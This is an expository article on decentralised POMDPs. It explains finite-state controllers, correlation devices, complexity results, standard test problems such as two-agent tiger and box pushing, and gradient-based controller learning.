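# Finite-state controllers and correlation devices for cooperative agents with partial observations

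## Teams whose members act on local observations

Finite-state controllers and correlation devices are tools for planning the behaviour of a team whose members share a goal but make different observations. A finite-state controller is a machine that uses a fixed amount of memory to store one member's rule for acting. A correlation device is a random signal that every member sees, which lets the members coordinate without exchanging messages. Both belong to the theory of the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, a general model of cooperative planning under uncertainty. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) lists applications including Mars rovers that choose which samples to collect, routers that pass packets to their neighbours, and queues that accept jobs or pass them on while observing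 only the queues next to them.

Control theorists had worked on such team problems since at least the early 1970s. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) introduced the model under its present name in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000.

### The model

For two agents, a Dec-POMDP consists of the following parts:

- S, a finite set of states of the environment, with b₀, the probability of each state at the start;
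- A₁ and A₂, the finite sets of actions open to each agent;
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂;
- R(s, a₁, a₂), the reward, a single number that the team earns together;
- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the finite sets of observations each agent can receive;
- O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂), the probability that agent 1 observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂ after those actions have led to s′;
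- γ, the discount factor, with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

Adding more agents only lengthens the lists of actions and observations. With a single agent, the model reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If that agent also observes the state, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

At every step both agents act simultaneously, the environment changes state, and each agent receives its own observation. Neither agent sees the state, the other's action or the other's observation. The agents also do not see the reward. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that a visible reward could reveal something about the state, and the model requires all such information to be in the observations. Planning is done centrally beforehand, using the full model. Each agent then carries out its part of the plan independently.

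At step t, agent i can base its action only on its local history, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. A local policy maps such histories to actions, and a joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. If a local policy is deterministic, the agent only needs to record its observations, because it can work out its past actions from them. For a finite number of steps, Oliehoek and colleagues prove that at least one deterministic joint policy is optimal. This result applies to agents that can remember their whole history, and randomness can help when memory is limited.

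The value of a joint policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, a₁ₜ, a₂ₜ) | b₀, π ]

In a finite-horizon problem, the sum stops after h steps and the discount is optional. In an infinite-horizon problem, which suits networks and robots in continuous use, the sum never stops, and the discount keeps it finite. If no single reward exceeds Rmax in absolute value, the absolute value of the total is at most Rmax/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, one point per step forever adds up to 10 after discounting, and a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a per cent of its undiscounted value.

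### Why a belief about the state is not enough

A single agent does not have to carry its history around. It can keep a belief b, a probability for each state, and revise it by Bayes' rule after taking action a and observing o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

Karl Åström showed in 1965 that this belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history helps the agent to choose. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) describe in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* how this turns a POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. Most single-agent methods are based on this conversion.

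The tiger problem shows how belief tracking works and where it fails for a team. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other, with even odds. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If a lone agent hears it on the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. A second sound from the left would raise that belief to 0.97, while a sound from the right would return it to 0.5. As long as the agent only listens, the order of the sounds doesn't matter, and it needs to remember only the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right.

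Suppose two agents listen independently, and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left. It believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, but the probability that agent 2 also heard it on the left is only 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. In about one case in four, agent 2 heard it on the right. Whether agent 1 should open the right-hand door depends on how agent 2 will act on what it heard, since the pair earns most by opening the correct door together.

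An agent soon cannot compute even its belief about where the tiger is. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and both agents hear an uninformative sound. An agent that was listening at the time cannot tell that this has happened. To apply Bayes' rule, it would need to know its partner's action, which depends on observations that only the partner received.

A team member therefore needs a distribution over the states and over what the others will do from now on. Seuken and Zilberstein (2012), in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, call this a multi-agent belief state. If agent 1's partner has a fixed policy, agent 1 can compute this distribution by treating the partner's history as another hidden part of the environment, which makes the task a POMDP again. But the planner has to find the partner's policy too, and how good that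 policy is depends on agent 1's. Seuken and Zilberstein stress that a local policy has no value on its own, because value is defined only for a joint policy with a given start.

### How fast the policies multiply

For a finite horizon one can write a deterministic local policy as a policy tree. The root holds the first action, each possible observation leads along a branch to the next action, and so on down to the last step. A tree for h + 1 steps consists of a root action and, for every observation, a tree for h steps. If N(h) is the number of different trees for h steps, then

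N(h + 1) = |A| · N(h)^|Ω|, which gives N(h) = |A|^((|Ω|^h − 1)/(|Ω| − 1))

With two actions and two observations there are 2 trees for one step and 8 for two steps; Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, draw all eight. Three steps allow 128. The formula gives these counts for one agent in three of the standard test problems:

| Steps | Tiger (3 actions, 2 observations) | Meeting in a grid (5 actions, 4 observations) | Box pushing (4 actions, 5 observations) |
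|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 3,125 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ | 8.3 × 10⁹³ |

A planner has to choose a pair of trees, so each of these numbers must be squared. For the tiger problem, the smallest of the three, four steps already give about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies. The number of joint policies is doubly exponential in the horizon and exponential in the number of agents. It does not depend on the number of states, which affects only the computation needed to evaluate each joint policy. That computation grows linearly with the number of states, as Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) remark in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*.

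Some of this growth is avoidable when agents are interchangeable. Karabulut and Braun record only how many agents follow each tree, not which ones. Twelve agents with eight trees each have 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint policies, but only 50,388 different combinations of counts. This slows the growth as agents are added but does not change the growth with the horizon.

If a task never ends, the tree must be infinitely deep, and no computer can store it. A planner can cut the tree off at some depth or replace it with a finite-state controller, which reuses the same few memory states.

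### The complexity of the unrestricted problem

A cleverer method almost certainly cannot avoid the enumeration in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward within a finite horizon shorter than the number of states. This problem is P-complete for an MDP, so it can be solved in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. They proved that it is NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time. Because NEXP is strictly larger than P, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the Dec-POMDP problem. Any exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time on the worst instances.

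The proof is based on a tiling puzzle, which asks whether an n × n board can be filled using given types of square tile, subject to rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. In the matching Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two positions on the board at random, bit by bit, and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile. The team loses a point if the answers could not belong to one correct tiling, for example if both agents had the same position but named different tiles. Neither agent knows which position the other received, so the team can be sure of never losing a point only if both agents' policies encode the same complete, correct tiling. This is hard because the board has exponentially more squares than its coordinates have bits. If the agents could compare positions before answering, they would only have to satisfy the rules for the two squares they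 were shown.

Finding a joint policy within a fixed error of the optimum is also NEXP-complete, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein that Oliehoek and colleagues cite. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that the problem drops to NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the state and neither agent influences the other's transitions or observations, but that adding goal states alone does not change the complexity. These are worst-case results, and many particular problems are much easier.

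With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question about K correctly for every instance. Madani and others proved this in 1999 for a single agent, which is a special case of a team. Approximation is still possible because discounting limits the total reward after step t to at most γᵗ⁺¹Rmax/(1 − γ). Once t is large enough to make this bound smaller than a chosen ε, a plan that is optimal for t steps is within ε of the best infinite-horizon value, and there are only finitely many such plans to search. Bernstein and colleagues base their proof of convergence on this argument. It is compatible with undecidability because ever closer approximations may never determine whether the best value is exactly K or slightly less.

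The guarantee has little practical use by itself. In a problem with γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and four observations, limiting the error to 0.1 requires t = 43, and a single policy tree of that depth has about 2.6 × 10²⁵ decision points.

### Five test problems

Five small problems for two agents recur in the work on controllers, all with γ = 0.9 in the infinite-horizon experiments.

| Problem | States | Actions per agent | Observations per agent | Best value with shared observations |
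|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 2 | 5 (or 2) | – |
| Two-agent tiger | 2 | 3 | 2 | 59.817 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 3 | 2 | – |
| Meeting in a grid | 16 | 5 | 4 (or 2) | 7.129 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 4 | 5 | 183.936 |

In the *broadcast channel* problem, two agents share a line and decide at each step whether to send a message. A message that gets through earns 1, but if both agents send, the messages collide and neither gets through. At each step, agent 1 has a message waiting with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.1. At the start, only agent 1 has one. Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2012), in *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs*, use five observations, while Seuken and Zilberstein use two, so results from different papers may not be for exactly the same problem.

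The *two-agent tiger* problem offers each agent three actions: listen, open the left door or open the right door. Listening carries a small penalty. Opening the treasure door earns a reward, and opening the tiger's door brings a heavy penalty. The reward is larger, and the penalty smaller, if both agents open the same door together. The game continues after a door opens.

The *recycling robots* collect cans in an office. Each robot may look for a small can, look for a large one or recharge. Each small can picked up earns 2. A large can earns 5, but only if both robots go for it in the same step; a robot that tries alone earns nothing. Looking for a large can also drains the battery more, and the battery level is either high or low. Each robot knows its own battery level but not its partner's.

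In the *meeting in a grid* problem, two robots start at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and earn 1 for every step they spend on the same square. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.6. Each robot senses only whether there is a wall to its left or right, so it cannot detect the other robot. Bernstein and colleagues count four observations. *Optimizing fixed-size stochastic controllers for POMDPs and decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2009) counts two, presumably because every square in a grid this small has a wall on exactly one of those sides.

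*Box pushing*, which Seuken and Zilberstein introduced as a harder test, uses a four-by-three grid with two small boxes and a large one in the middle row. The two agents can turn left, turn right, move forward or stay, and each action succeeds with probability 0.9. Each agent sees only what is directly in front of it: an empty square, a wall, the other agent, a small box or a large box. Pushing a small box to the top row gives a reward of 10. Pushing the large box there gives 100, but it moves only if both agents push at once. An agent that bumps into a wall or an immovable box receives a penalty of 5, and every step carries a penalty of 0.1 per agent. When a box reaches the top row, everything returns to its starting place.

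The last column of the table comes from Bernstein and colleagues, who computed the reward a central planner could get if it received both agents' observations at every step and chose both actions. No joint policy without communication can do better, because the planner could imitate it by ignoring the extra information. But the bound leaves out what makes these problems hard, which is that each agent must act on its own observations. In the tiger problem, a central planner that hears two sounds from the left is 97 per cent sure after one round of listening, and its two agents never open different doors by mistake. Agents on their own need at least two rounds to be as sure, and still do not know what their partner has heard. Bernstein and colleagues call the figures a "very loose upper bound". A controller that scores far below 59.817 on the tiger problem may be poor, or may be close to the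 best that two separated agents can do.

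## Finite-state controllers as local policies, 1980 to 2003

Researchers call the memory states of a finite-state controller its nodes. The current node determines how the agent acts, and each observation moves the agent to its next node.

Research on finite memory began before the term Dec-POMDP existed. *Control of Finite-State, Finite Memory Stochastic Systems*, a 1974 thesis, dealt with several controllers that have different information. Loren Platzman studied the single-agent case in an MIT thesis, *Finite memory estimation and control of finite probabilistic systems*, and in a 1980 article. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) traces the model now in use, a machine that takes observations as inputs and outputs actions, to Platzman and later authors.

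Another way to store a single agent's policy is to divide the space of beliefs into regions and assign an action to each. Edward Sondik built an algorithm on this idea in 1978. Hansen (2013) explains in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, first presented in 1998, that nobody knew how to compute the value of such a policy directly, so Sondik's algorithm had to convert it into a controller. This step was so complicated that the algorithm went unused. Hansen stored the policy as a controller from the start and improved it by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and changing it. Hansen also pointed out that an agent can run a controller without tracking a belief. Members of a team need this because they usually cannot compute a belief.

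### Nodes, actions and transitions

A stochastic controller for agent i consists of:

- Qᵢ, a finite set of nodes;
- qᵢ⁰, the start node;
- P(aᵢ | qᵢ), the probability of choosing action aᵢ in node qᵢ;
- P(qᵢ′ | qᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ), the probability of moving to node qᵢ′ after taking action aᵢ in node qᵢ and observing oᵢ.

If all these probabilities are 0 or 1, the controller is deterministic and fits in a small table. This one has three nodes and would suit an agent in the tiger problem that only ever opens the right-hand door:

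| Node | Action | Next node after a sound from the left | Next node after a sound from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Listen | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Listen | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Open the right door | 1 | 1 |

At the first step the agent is in node 1 and listens. If it hears the tiger on the left, it moves to node 2 and listens again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, it moves to node 3 and opens the right-hand door at the third step. It then returns to node 1, whatever it hears next.

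Suppose instead that the sounds come from the right, the left and the left. The first sound leaves the agent in node 1, and the other two bring it to node 3 as before. If its partner has only listened, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97 in the earlier case and 0.85 in this one. The agent opens the door in both cases because node 3 does not record the sound from the right. A controller with more nodes could distinguish the two cases.

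An agent with a stochastic controller draws its action and its next node at random. Bernstein and colleagues give an example of a two-node controller for a robot in a grid meeting problem. In node 1, the robot moves up with probability 0.89 and stays where it is with probability 0.11. If it stays and senses a wall on its right, it remains in node 1 with probability 0.85 and moves to node 2 with probability 0.15. The transition can depend on the action as well as the observation, which matters here because the node alone does not determine the robot's action.

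An agent whose controller has few nodes can still remember the distant past. It can remember an event indefinitely by staying within one group of nodes after the event happens. A reactive policy, by contrast, uses only the latest observation and is a controller with one node per observation. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, first presented in 1999, stress that a finite controller limits how many events an agent can remember, not how long ago they happened.

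For the tiger problem, there are 3³ × 3⁶ = 19,683 ways to fill in a three-node controller's table, compared with more than 14 million policy trees for only four steps.

### The value of a joint controller

For a single agent with a fixed controller, the pair of current node and current state forms a Markov chain: the probabilities of the next pair depend only on the present one. For a team, the same is true of the state together with every agent's node. This makes a joint controller easy to evaluate. With two agents, the value of starting in nodes q₁ and q₂ and in state s is

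V(q₁, q₂, s) = Σ P(a₁ | q₁) P(a₂ | q₂) [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) P(q₁′ | q₁, a₁, o₁) P(q₂′ | q₂, a₂, o₂) V(q₁′, q₂′, s′) ]

The first sum runs over both agents' actions, and the second over the next state, both observations and both next nodes. The terms P(a₁ | q₁) P(a₂ | q₂) and P(q₁′ | q₁, a₁, o₁) P(q₂′ | q₂, a₂, o₂) are products because each agent independently draws its action based on its own node, and its next node based on its own node, action and observation. Each additional agent adds one factor to each product. The agents' behaviour can still be correlated, because the function O may give them related observations, which influence their later nodes.

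When the planner evaluates a given joint controller, all the probabilities are known, so the only unknowns are the values V, and the equations are linear in them. There is one equation for each combination of a state and one node per agent. In the tiger problem, two agents with three nodes each give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 equations. Controllers of the same size give 144 equations for meeting in a grid and 900 for box pushing. Each additional agent multiplies the number of equations by its number of nodes, so ten agents with three nodes each would give 118,098 equations in a problem with two states.

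In matrix form the equations are V = C + γTV. The vector C holds the expected immediate reward for each combination, and the matrix T holds the probabilities of moving from one combination to another. The solution is

V = (I − γT)⁻¹ C

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because each row of T sums to 1 and γ is less than 1. The value of the joint controller from the given start is then Σₛ b₀(s) V(q₁⁰, q₂⁰, s).

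### Randomness when memory is short

Different parts of a maze can look alike to an agent with little memory, and a deterministic agent will then repeat the same mistake forever. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) used a two-state problem to show how much a random choice can help. *Solving POMDPs Using Quadratically Constrained Linear Programs* (Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2007) describes the same problem with actions A₁ and A₂. A₁ moves the environment from state 1 to state 2, and A₂ moves it from state 2 back to state 1. Otherwise, the state stays the same. The agent gets a reward of R each time the state changes and −R each time it doesn't. It receives the same observation in both states, so it cannot tell them apart.

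With R = 10, γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, four simple controllers have these values:

| Controller | Value |
|---|---|
| One node, always A₁ | −80 |
| One node, always A₂ | −100 |
| One node, a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Two nodes, A₁ and A₂ in turn | 100 |

Always choosing A₁ earns 10 once and then loses 10 at every step, for a value of 10 − 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = −80. Choosing by a fair coin flip is right half the time in either state, so the expected reward is 0 at every step. Alternating changes the state every time and earns 10 forever. Even if the start state is 2, alternating loses 10 only once and then earns 10 at every step, for a value of 80.

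All these differences grow in proportion to R, and in this problem adding a second node improves the policy far more than randomizing its actions does. Singh and colleagues concluded that the best random policy without memory can be arbitrarily better than every deterministic one, and that a policy with memory can be arbitrarily better still.

The other one-node controllers show where the benefit of randomness comes from. Let d be the probability of A₁ minus the probability of A₂. The first step then earns 10d on average. From the second step on, the state depends only on the previous action, since A₁ always leaves the environment in state 2 and A₂ always leaves it in state 1. The expected reward at each of these steps works out as −10d², and the total value is

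V = 10d − 90d²

The best choice is d = 1/18, which means choosing A₁ with a probability of about 0.53, and its value is 0.28. A fair coin is therefore very slightly worse than the best one-node controller when the agent knows it starts in state 1, but it is the best one-node controller when both starts are equally likely.

The squared term arises because the agent uses the same node at every step, so the same probability affects both the state it reaches and what it does there. An agent with unlimited memory can give every history its own node, and no history occurs twice. The value is then linear in the action probabilities at any one history, if everything else is held fixed, so some single action does at least as well as any random choice. The planner can therefore replace the random choices with deterministic ones, one by one and for each agent in turn, without losing value.

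This argument works for any finite number of steps. A long enough finite plan comes within any chosen ε > 0 of the best infinite-horizon value, so a deterministic joint controller large enough to store that plan does too.

### How many nodes an agent needs

Hansen notes that not every POMDP has an optimal finite-state controller, so a finite controller may come ever closer to the optimum without reaching it. His nine single-agent test problems had about nine states on average. Five of them had small optimal controllers. On the other four, the algorithm produced controllers with a few hundred nodes and still had not reached the optimum. Hansen concluded that a problem's difficulty depends mainly on how large a controller it needs for good performance, and less on the number of states, actions and observations.

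The required size also depends on which starting beliefs the controller must handle. In one of the nine problems, a small maze called Cheese, five nodes are enough for an agent that is equally likely to start in any state. Hansen's policy iteration, which optimizes value for every possible starting belief, needed fourteen.

No algorithm can compute the smallest sufficient number of nodes for every problem. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) points this out, citing a 1999 result by Madani and others. If a program could compute how many nodes are enough to exceed a given value K whenever some controller can exceed it, a planner could evaluate every deterministic controller up to that size and learn whether K can be exceeded. The 1999 result shows that this question is undecidable.

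Planners therefore tend to choose a number of nodes and look for the best controller of that size. This problem is decidable, but Meuleau and colleagues proved that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard even for a single agent. They treated each pair of a node and a state as one state of a larger problem, in which the agent sees the node but not the original state. A controller is then a reactive policy for the larger problem, and Michael Littman had already proved that finding the best such policy is NP-hard.

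Exact search was still practical for small controllers. Meuleau and colleagues filled in the controller one entry at a time. They discarded a partial controller if its upper bound, the value the agent could get if it also saw the state, was lower than the value of a complete controller they had already found. This branch-and-bound search found the best deterministic four-node controllers for mazes of 9 to 989 states. The largest maze took less than six hours. The running time grew almost linearly with the number of states, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of controller entries.

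### Improving a controller by its gradient

Stochastic controllers allow another kind of search. Their value changes smoothly with their probabilities, so a program can repeatedly adjust all the probabilities in the direction in which the value rises fastest. This direction is the gradient. Meuleau and colleagues calculated it exactly by differentiating the matrix equation. For any parameter x of the controller,

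∂V/∂x = (I − γT)⁻¹ [ ∂C/∂x + γ (∂T/∂x) V ]

The bracket gives the effect of a small change in x on the immediate reward and on what follows the next transition. The inverse matrix sums this effect over all the times when the changed probability matters. With suitable steps, the search ends at a local optimum.

The formula ignores the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In the two-state problem, suppose both starts are equally likely and the controller always chooses A₁. The derivative of the value is then −990 with respect to the probability of A₁ and −630 with respect to that of A₂. A program that lowers both probabilities, resets the negative one to zero and rescales the other to 1 ends up with the same controller. But moving probability from A₁ to A₂ would raise the value, because the derivative for A₂ is less negative. Meuleau and colleagues projected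 the gradient onto the valid probabilities, which gives a step in this direction. Amato and colleagues observe that some corrections of this kind improve the controller in the two-state problem while others leave it stuck.

Branch and bound was clearly faster than gradient ascent in experiments where an agent carried loads along a corridor. The agent received a reward each time it returned to the unloading place after visiting the loading place. It could not see whether it was loaded, and all the places between the two ends looked the same. A controller with two nodes can solve this task. The gradient calculation became numerically unstable as the corridor grew longer.

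Both methods must go through every state and need a complete model of the environment. In *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments*, also from 1999, Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (2013) instead estimated the gradient from sampled trials. They extended an algorithm by Leemon Baird and Andrew Moore that learned only reactive policies.

The probability of a particular trial is a product of factors. Some belong to the environment, and the others are the controller's action and transition probabilities. The logarithm of the product is a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from its derivative because they do not depend on the controller. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing the model. For a parameter w, one trial contributes

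Σₜ γᵗ rₜ Σⱼ ∂/∂w [ ln P(aⱼ | qⱼ) + ln P(qⱼ | qⱼ₋₁, oⱼ) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the inner sum covers all steps j up to t. In these controllers the next node depends on the previous node and the observation but not on the action, although according to the paper adding the action is easy. Each reward is credited to every earlier choice of action or node. On average over many trials, choices that tend to precede high rewards become more likely.

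To keep the probabilities valid, the authors expressed them through unrestricted weights by the softmax formula:

P(a | q) = exp(w(q, a)/θ) / Σ exp(w(q, b)/θ)

The sum is over all actions b, and the constant θ, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences between the weights affect the probabilities. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1 for any finite weights. The search can approach a deterministic controller but never reach it, because that would require infinite weights.

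On a corridor with five places, the exact gradient was much faster than sampling at γ = 0.9. The two were about equal at γ = 0.995, and sampling was faster at higher values. A harder test was to balance a pole on a moving cart without seeing the speed of either. Reactive policies failed because they cannot compare successive positions. Among controllers with 2, 3, 4 and 10 nodes, those with more nodes did better. Performance rose in sudden steps, and the experiment stopped at 500,000 iterations, before it was clear where the improvement would end.

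### One controller for each member of a team

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) applied this method to teams. After each trial, each agent adjusted the weights of its own controller using its own nodes, actions and observations. During training, all agents also received the shared reward, which agents cannot see while they act in the Dec-POMDP model.

One might expect agents that learn separately to pull in different directions. Peshkin and colleagues proved that they do not: together they make exactly the update that a central program would make if it followed the gradient for all the controllers at once. The reason is the product over agents. For two agents,

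ln [ P(a₁ | q₁) P(a₂ | q₂) ] = ln P(a₁ | q₁) + ln P(a₂ | q₂)

The second term does not depend on agent 1's weights, so its derivative with respect to them is zero. Agent 1 does not need to observe agent 2's actions, because the reward reflects their effect. But the agents must learn from the same trials and update at the same time.

Choosing independently also limits what the team can do. Peshkin and colleagues imagine one agent choosing a drink and another choosing a dish. The best plan is vodka with pickles 10 per cent of the time and milk with cereal the rest of the time. If each agent keeps to these proportions but chooses independently, 18 per cent of the meals are mismatched. To avoid this, the agents would need a shared source of randomness.

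The method finds a local optimum, which may be poor. Peshkin and colleagues compared local optima with Nash equilibria, joint policies that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone. They showed that a local optimum need not be an equilibrium, because one agent might gain from a large change even if every small change lowers the value. They also argued that every strict equilibrium, where any change by one agent alone lowers the value, is a local optimum. Their proof considers only changes by one agent at a time, so it does not rule out a gain when several agents change together. For example, the function −x² − y² + 3xy falls if either x or y alone moves away from zero, but rises if both increase together from zero by the same amount.

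In a small coordination game, the method could stop at a suboptimal joint policy. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, which gives the team 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and the team gets 10 if they match and −10 if they differ. If agent 2 picks its first action with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, agent 1 cannot expect more than 5 from the risky branch, so it does best to choose the safe one. Agent 2 then has no reason to become more predictable.

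The learning agents typically moved towards this equilibrium at first. But softmax keeps agent 1's probability of taking the risky branch above zero, so agent 2 still gained slightly from committing to one action. Once it did, the risky branch became attractive to agent 1. All ten runs ended close to the maximum of 10.

The larger experiment was a simulated soccer game on a six-by-five grid, with two learning agents against one opponent that followed a fixed strategy. Each agent saw who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring squares. The experiment compared separate gradient learners with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, run by a central controller that received both agents' observations. Q-learning was erratic under these conditions and sometimes settled on bad policies. The gradient learners did considerably better, although each had less information. They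 also made use of their partner, since they did significantly worse against a defensive opponent and a greedy one when they could not pass the ball.

These soccer players used reactive policies. Giving each agent a four-node controller instead did not appreciably improve the results. Four-node controllers did beat centrally controlled Q-learning in games of two against two, but that comparison does not separate the effect of memory from that of the learning method. Against a defender and more than two greedy opponents, both agents learned to run to their own goal and stay there for the rest of the game. How far any of these policies was from the best possible one could not be determined, because solving the game exactly was computationally impractical.

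## The correlation device, 2005 to 2009

Agents that randomize separately cannot match their random choices, so the diners in Peshkin and colleagues' example sometimes got vodka with cereal. In game theory, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) had already offered a remedy, which was to let players base their actions on random events outside the game. Aumann was mainly interested in events whose probabilities people disagree about, such as horse races and elections, but the paper became best known for the case in which everyone agrees on the probabilities.

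Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, go through one of Aumann's examples. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column at the same time. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Without any signal, the best Nash equilibrium gives each player 4.67 on average. Now suppose a device draws the letter A, B or C with equal probability. It tells player 1 only whether the letter is A, and player 2 only whether it is C. Player 1 chooses the bottom row on A and the top row otherwise, and player 2 chooses the right column on C and the left column otherwise. The payoffs are (7, 2) on A, (6, 6) on B and (2, 7) on C, so each player gets 5 on average. Neither can gain by deviating. For example, if player 1 learns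 that the letter is not A, player 2 is equally likely to choose left or right, so the top row gives player 1 an average of 4, the middle row 1.5 and the bottom row 3.5.

This arrangement would fail if both players saw the letter. If the letter were B, player 1 would know that player 2 was choosing left and would switch to the bottom row to get 7 instead of 6. Members of a team have no conflict of interest, so they can all see the whole signal.

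A team that acts only once does not need a signal. Its expected reward with a signal is an average over the possible signals, so it could do at least as well by always acting as it would after the signal with the highest expected reward. Signals become useful when a team acts repeatedly with little memory. An agent with one node has to use the same action probabilities at every step, unless it and its partners use a signal to change their behaviour together.

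### How the device works

Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein (2005), in *Bounded Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs*, added a correlation device to the finite-state controllers of a team. The device consists of:

- C, a finite set of device states;
- P(c′ | c), the probability that the device moves from state c to state c′.

At every step, all agents see the current device state c. Agent i chooses its action with probability P(aᵢ | qᵢ, c) and its next node with probability P(qᵢ′ | qᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ, c). The device then moves to its next state. If the device has only one state, the signal never changes and the agents act independently, as before.

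The transition rule determines what kind of signal the agents get. If P(c′ | c) is the same for every c, the signal is drawn independently at each step. If the device stays in its current state with probability 0.95, the agents follow one pattern of behaviour for 20 steps on average and then switch together. A device that goes through its states in a fixed order is not random and serves as a shared clock.

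For a given c, the agents still choose independently. Their choices are correlated because they all depend on the same c:

P(a₁, a₂ | q₁, q₂) = Σ P(c) P(a₁ | q₁, c) P(a₂ | q₂, c)

The sum is over the device states. With one device state for each pair of actions, two agents can produce any joint distribution of actions at a given step. The diners need only two device states, one for each matching meal.

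The value of a joint controller now also depends on the device state:

V(q₁, q₂, s, c) = Σ P(a₁ | q₁, c) P(a₂ | q₂, c) [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) P(q₁′ | q₁, a₁, o₁, c) P(q₂′ | q₂, a₂, o₂, c) P(c′ | c) V(q₁′, q₂′, s′, c′) ]

The second sum now runs over the next device state as well. The equations for evaluating a given joint controller are still linear, but there are |C| times as many. For box pushing with three nodes per agent, a two-state device raises the number of equations from 900 to 1,800. The planner can also choose the device's starting state.

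The environment does not affect the device, so its signal contains no information about what any agent has observed. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the planner could draw all the random numbers beforehand and give every agent a copy. A more compact method is to give all agents the same pseudo-random number generator with the same seed. Each agent then computes the same device state at every step without exchanging messages. Knowing c helps an agent predict its partner's choice, which depends on c, but the partner's node remains hidden. Agents that share entangled particles can also coordinate without messages, and they can achieve correlations that no list of random numbers can reproduce.

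### A two-agent example

In their longer 2009 article on policy iteration, Bernstein and colleagues extended the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues to a team of two agents, who each choose action A or B. In state 1, the team receives a reward of R if both choose A, and the environment moves to state 2. In state 2, the team receives R if both choose B, and the environment moves back to state 1. Any other pair of actions gives a reward of −R and leaves the state unchanged. As in the original problem, the agents cannot tell the states apart.

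With R = 10, γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, four joint controllers have these values:

| Joint controller | Value |
|---|---|
| One node each, a separate fair coin for each agent | −50 |
| One node each, one shared fair coin | 0 |
| Two nodes each, A and B in turn, no device | 100 |
| One node each, a device that alternates between two states | 100 |

With separate coins, all four pairs of actions are equally likely. One of them earns 10 and the other three lose 10, so the team loses 5 per step on average, for a total of −5/(1 − 0.9) = −50. With a shared coin, both agents choose A on heads and B on tails, so they act like the single agent in the original problem and get the same value that agent gets with a fair coin, which is 0. The difference between the two values grows in proportion to R.

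Bernstein and colleagues remark that no independent policy without memory does better than the separate fair coins "for all states", meaning that no such policy has a higher value from both start states at once. A team that knows it starts in state 1 can do slightly better by having each agent choose A with probability 0.54, which raises the value from state 1 to −49.3 but lowers the value from state 2 to −52.2.

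To alternate without a device, each agent needs two nodes. In node 1 it chooses A and moves to node 2, and in node 2 it chooses B and moves back.

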